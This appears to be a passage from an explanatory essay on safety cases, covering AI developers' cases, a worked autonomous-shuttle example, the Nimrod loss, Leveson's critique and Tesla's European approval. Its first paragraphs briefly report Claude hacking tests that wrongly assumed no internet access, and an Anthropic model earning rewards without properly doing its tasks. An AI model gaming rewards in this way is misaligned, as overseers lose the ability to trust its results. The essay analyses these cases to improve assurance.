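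The taxonomy makes the gap in the Claude incidents easier to see. "The test model cannot reach the internet" is a claim about a constraint on the environment, so it needed experimental evidence, such as a failed attempt to connect. Evidence about the model's capabilities couldn't support it. However, classifying a claim correctly doesn't show that it is true, and a well-organised case could still have contained the same mistake.

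### Should developers borrow from safety engineering?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that frontier developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Many published examples focus on the decision to release a model, and their main argument is that tests found no dangerous behaviour. The paper compares this with aviation, where engineers make aircraft safe through decisions over the whole life of the design, and testing is only part of the evidence.

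Anthropic's training records show what such evidence could look like for AI. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training after a model began earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. A safety case could use these records to explain which causes of bad behaviour the developer looked for and how it dealt with them. But the later incidents involving Claude show that a careful process can still leave serious faults in a model.

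One objection to borrowing these methods is that AI differs from the technology they were made for. Traditional safety engineering relies on stable designs and known ways of failing, and a fault tree needs identifiable failures. Unlike with a shuttle's brakes, people misusing a model look for gaps in its tests, and a sufficiently capable model might do so itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce safety cases that give high assurance, because securing advanced models and ruling out deception are so difficult. He also worries that writing a safety case harms people's judgement, and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence.

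Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This answers Greenblatt's objection only if companies are willing to record evidence against their own plans. A team that has already chosen a release date may still look mainly for reassuring results. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory approach, even in industries that have used them for decades.

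Developers of general-purpose models can already use hazard searches, records of assumptions and tests with deliberate faults, because these methods don't require a complete specification or a known failure rate. A hazard record for the hacking tests could have listed "no internet access" as an assumption, named the person responsible and required a connection test before each run. Numerical targets and integrity levels are much harder to apply, because nobody can yet show how often a frontier model fails across all its uses. Until someone can, a developer can better justify releasing a model to a limited group, for stated purposes and with a working way to withdraw it, than claiming that the model is safe for everyone.

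## Reviewing the case and keeping it valid

The shuttle operator sends its finished safety case to an independent assessor before the town decides whether to open the service. The assessor can't repeat all the work. The Office of Rail and Road suggests checking a sample or doing a vertical audit, in which the assessor follows one part of the case from top to bottom. For door trapping, the assessor would start at the hazard record, read R5 and the test plan, look at individual trial results, and then visit the depot to see whether the doors in service have the same sensors as the test rig.

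For the case as a whole, the assessor checks whether the hazard search seems complete, whether the team had good reasons for dismissing small risks, and whether someone is responsible for each hazard. The assessor should also report the limits of the review, such as that nobody examined the source code. In the railway industry, the company making a change remains responsible for its safety even if the assessor's report is favourable.

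### Questions for each argument

For a compliance argument, the assessor asks whether the clause covers this hazard in this service. The assessor has to read the clause itself, because the operator's summary may overstate what it covers. For example, if the authority approved the shuttle for wet and dry roads but not for snow, and the operator plans to run all winter, the certificate is genuine but doesn't support the winter service.

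A design argument needs evidence that the measure works under the conditions in which it is needed. Even if the remote assistance centre answers every test call on a quiet afternoon, passengers may not be able to reach it in a storm, when they need it most and hundreds of people sheltering in the market hall are also using the mobile network. The assessor could ask for a drill during the town's summer festival, when the network is just as busy.

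For a quantitative argument, the assessor changes the inputs to see whether a small change reverses the result. With the lower speed around the market, the shuttles would still meet the injury target if dangerous encounters rose from 0.2 to 0.3 per hour, or if β, the share of detector misses that also defeat the backup, rose from 5% to 8%. An assessor who changed one input at a time would miss that both changes together give 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, which exceeds the target of 10⁻⁷. A wet December market could easily cause both, since it brings bigger crowds and more dark coats.

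### Looking for reasons a claim may be false

Hawkins distinguishes between rebutting a claim with evidence that it is false and undercutting it by challenging the link between the claim and its supporting evidence, in which case the claim may still be true. In the insulin pump example, a report from earlier pumps described allergic reactions to the pump's material. The hazard log didn't list these reactions, so the developers had to add a hazard to the log and a new branch to the claim tree.

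Developers can answer a challenge by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence argument, adding an argument about operation, or monitoring for the problem in service. The shuttle team could use all five for the claim that the backup stops the shuttle in at least 90% of cases when the detector misses a pedestrian. Meeting the injury target at the lower speed requires roughly this success rate. In 150 staged encounters with dummies, the backup failed seven times, which puts its failure rate below 9% with 95% confidence.

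| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| Laser pulses from other shuttles could confuse the lidar. | **Rebuttal:** engineers run several shuttles side by side, and the lidar still finds every dummy. |
| The monitor ignores objects lower than 40 cm, so it may miss someone who has fallen. | **Change:** engineers lower the limit, then repeat the tests and count the false alarms. |
| The dummies' new coats may reflect more laser light than old wet wool. | **Confidence argument:** engineers compare the dummies' coats with 50 wet coats borrowed from residents. |
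| Every test used a clean lidar. | **Operational argument:** staff clean each lidar every morning, and a self-check confirms it. |
| New clothes or vehicles may change whom the detector misses. | **Monitoring:** staff review a sample of roadside recordings every month. |

Now suppose another town with the same shuttles has recorded 20 pedestrians whom the detector missed, and the backup failed to stop for six of them. A backup with a 10% failure rate would do this badly only about 1% of the time. The operator should withdraw the claim until it can explain the difference. It should not pool the results, even though 13 failures in 170 cases is 7.6% and looks acceptable, because the six failures involved people on real streets, while most of the 170 cases involved dummies.

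A team could invent trivial challenges indefinitely, so Hawkins recommends concentrating on those that could seriously threaten the case. He would also record the defeated challenges in a separate view, to avoid cluttering the main argument. An assessor can then see which challenges the team considered and why it rejected them.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod whose safety case was less than two years old caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

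*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts his review's finding that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the manufacturer. No one who operated or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed. The manufacturer handed it over during a PowerPoint session, and it was signed off at the same session, even though 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. An assessor could have discovered this by asking for a list of the open hazards.

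The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The Nimrod had a history of fuel leaks and was getting older, but many of those involved assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Having the defence company QinetiQ as an independent adviser, as mentioned in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, did not help either.

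The same faults had appeared elsewhere. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors checked paperwork rather than what was happening on the ground. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that some were long partly to justify the consultants' invoices. He wanted short "risk cases", written in-house with the people who fly and repair the aircraft. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review* statement, 2009) and set up an independent airworthiness authority. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

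For the shuttles, the assessor could ask the person who cleans the lidars whether they know that the claim about the backup depends on the cleaning. If they don't, the safety case isn't yet part of how the service runs.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, thinks safety cases themselves encourage such failures. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. Hawkins also lists two related criticisms from her work, that companies write the safety case after finishing the design and that they treat it as paperwork.

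The bias may spread to the regulator. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* thread (2014), Andrew Rae reported Leveson's worry that regulators adopt the applicant's way of thinking instead of opposing it. Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the authorities don't suffer badly from the same bias. That's a fair question, but he assumed that they don't. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

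In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. To reduce this bias, Hawkins's later guidance requires developers to look for challenges to each level of the claim tree before they add the next. People who took no part in writing the case also review it at several points during development.

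This addresses the complaint about timing well, because an objection can still change the design. It does less about bias, since the people who raise most of the challenges also want to dismiss them and may choose easy ones. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump and says the method still needs validation on more complex systems.

The operator could at least measure how well its reviewers find errors. It could plant ten errors in a copy of the case, such as a wrong test date or an assumption with no evidence. If the reviewers find seven of the ten, along with 14 genuine errors, they have probably found about 70% of the genuine ones too, which suggests that there were 20 in total and six remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because planted errors are usually easier to find than those that come from the team's own blind spots.

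### Independence and access to evidence

A British rail company chooses its own assessor and may use its own staff. The Office of Rail and Road expects in-house assessors to have different managers, to have had no part in developing the safety measures, and to be free from commercial pressure. Involving the assessor early makes independence harder to maintain. If the assessor suggests a new door sensor, they will later have to judge it. The assessor should therefore explain what is wrong and leave the solution to the operator. The town could also hold the assessor's fee, so that payment doesn't depend on the operator's satisfaction.

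An assessment can be hard for outsiders to check, as the case of Tesla's driver assistance system shows. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, won't publish its reasons for approving the system, saying the details are Tesla's commercial secrets, according to Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*. RDW says it tested the system extensively on tracks and public roads, but hasn't said how it measured safety. Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. RDW maintains that the decision was its own, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), which summarises the same Reuters investigation. Six other European regulators also refuse to release test data, including what they received from RDW.

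Reuters later obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some success in setting the test methods. It also balked at a €365,000 bill, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is routine and doesn't compromise its independence. An authority needs that contact to understand the system it is testing, but a company that helps to choose the tests will favour ones it expects to pass.

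Outside review can expose weaknesses in a developer's evidence, as it did with Tesla's own studies of its self-driving system. Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, reported researchers' criticism that the American figures compared crashes severe enough to set off an airbag in Tesla's cars with crashes of all kinds in other cars. A European study compared professional drivers using the system with ordinary Tesla owners, and covered at most hundreds of thousands of miles with the system on. At the human rate in the American robotaxi comparison, one fatal crash per 45 million miles, 500,000 miles would produce about 0.01 fatal crashes. Tesla therefore counted substitutes such as honking and hard braking. Seven researchers told Reuters that the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

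According to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026), RDW denies that Tesla supplied misleading data and says it didn't rely on Tesla's statistics. Its own tests may well be better, but researchers can't read them to check for flaws, as they did with Tesla's studies. Other countries are relying on RDW's tests to decide how to vote. Loupia's *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (2026) reports that the French transport minister, who had opposed the system in July, announced on 4 December that France would vote for it.

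Some secrecy may be reasonable, because competitors could copy a published design and companies might tell regulators less if everything became public. But an authority can publish its acceptance criteria, the number and conditions of its tests, and the failures without revealing how the software works. The town could require this disclosure in its contract with the shuttle operator. The assessor would see everything, and residents would get a summary that includes the assessor's reservations.

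### Events that reopen an argument

Approval applies to the service as it was on the day of the decision. The Office of Rail and Road expects companies to update the hazard record after a significant change, a new hazard, new accident data or a changed assumption. For the shuttles, such events could affect the case like this:

| Event | Reopens first | Then check |
|---|---|---|
| The town lowers the speed limit near a school. | The compliance argument for R1 | The map and the distances for reading signs |
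| The manufacturer retrains the detector. | The design argument for R2 and the estimate for R3 | Every other claim that relies on detecting people |
| Road works divert the shuttles past a hospital. | The operational design domain | Encounter rates, stopping places, slopes and mobile coverage |
| A door closes on a passenger's coat. | The design argument for R5 | Anything else that uses the same sensors |
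| The street lights at two crossings fail. | The design argument for R2 | The miss rate in R3 |

To work out what an event affects, the operator needs a written record of how the claims depend on one another. Kelly and McDermid observe in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that many safety cases leave their context and assumptions unstated. Engineers assessing a change then have to infer them, and two engineers may reach different conclusions about the same change.

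People are still using the service while the operator investigates, so Hawkins recommends temporary restrictions, or a halt if necessary. For example, the shuttles could drive at 15 km/h after dark until the town repairs the street lights.

### Tying indicators to claims

The pending UN Regulation will require manufacturers to report serious events, but the operator wants to know about a weak claim before anyone is hurt. The operator can attach an indicator to the claim. An indicator consists of a measurement with a limit, a person who watches the measurement and an action to take when it passes the limit. The Office of Rail and Road points out that monitoring equipment needs procedures for reacting to its warnings. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's vehicle operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software still didn't allow for them.

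The estimate for R3 assumes that the detector misses about 1.2 people a year. The operator could reopen the estimate if roadside recordings show four or more misses in a year. If the assumption is correct, that would happen by chance in about 3% of years, so false alarms would be rare. But if the miss rate tripled, the operator would still see fewer than four misses in about half the years.

A faster indicator would be the distance at which the detector first recognises each pedestrian. The fleet collects thousands of these measurements, so a drop at dusk from 40 to 32 metres would show up within days. The operator must first use old recordings to check that the detector misses more pedestrians when these distances are shorter. Otherwise the indicator could have the same weakness as Tesla's count of honking.

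### Following one detector update through the case

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the detector to recognise people in hoods more reliably. The new version is larger and uses more of the computer that it shares with the sign reader. The operator goes through all eight requirements:

| Requirement | Effect of the update | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Speed limit | The sign reader responds 0.1 seconds later. | Adds 0.8 metres to the 16 it needs, still well within 25 |
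| R2 Crossings | The detector may miss different people. | Repeats the tests, with separate results for each group |
| R3 Injury rate | The miss rate and β both change. | Recalculates the estimate |
| R4 Heavy rain | The detector looks for people on the way to the stopping place. | Repeats the dummy tests in artificial rain, but keeps the rain-sensor and braking results |
| R5 Doors | None, if the interlock has its own computer. | Confirms this in the design records |
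| R6 Brakes | None. | Keeps the results |
| R7 Remote help | The path check relies on the detector, and the number of calls may change. | Repeats the tests with wrong approvals and counts calls |
| R8 Updates | The new version must stay out of service until it passes. | Keeps the software lock on |

Collecting enough new driving data would take years, so the team replays 4,000 difficult recorded encounters. The old detector misses 40 people and the new one misses 22. However, the old detector found eight of those 22, most of them in wheelchairs, so the service has become worse for wheelchair users even though the overall score has improved a great deal.

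The injury estimate may get worse too. Among the 40 people the old detector missed, the backup couldn't stop for two, which matches the assumed β of 5%. Suppose it can't stop for three of the 22 people the new detector misses, which makes β 13.6%. If the recordings reflect the mix of people on the route, the estimated injury rate rises by about half, even though the detector misses 45% fewer people. The rate is still within the target, but the data no longer support the claim that the backup stops the shuttle in at least 90% of cases. The operator could lower that figure to about 82%, because there are now fewer misses for the backup to handle. The whole increase depends on one extra person, though, so the team should stage more encounters before it relies on either number. It should also send the detector back for more training on wheelchair users.

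R7 is easier to overlook because testing the detector alone would not reveal an increase in late answers to the shuttles' calls for help. If the new detector mistakes more shadows for people, the shuttles will stop and ask for help more often. Suppose calls double from one every four operating hours to one every two. With three assistants on duty, the share of calls waiting more than 30 seconds would rise from 0.36% to 2.4%, and late answers from about 50 to 730 a year.

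Once the improved version has passed its tests, the operator can install it on two shuttles for a month. They will drive about 500 hours and have around 100 dangerous encounters, far too few to measure the miss rate. But the month is long enough to show a change in the number of calls, because the operator would expect about 125 at the old rate and 250 if the rate doubled. If calls double, the operator can put the old version back on both shuttles, since the existing evidence still covers that version.
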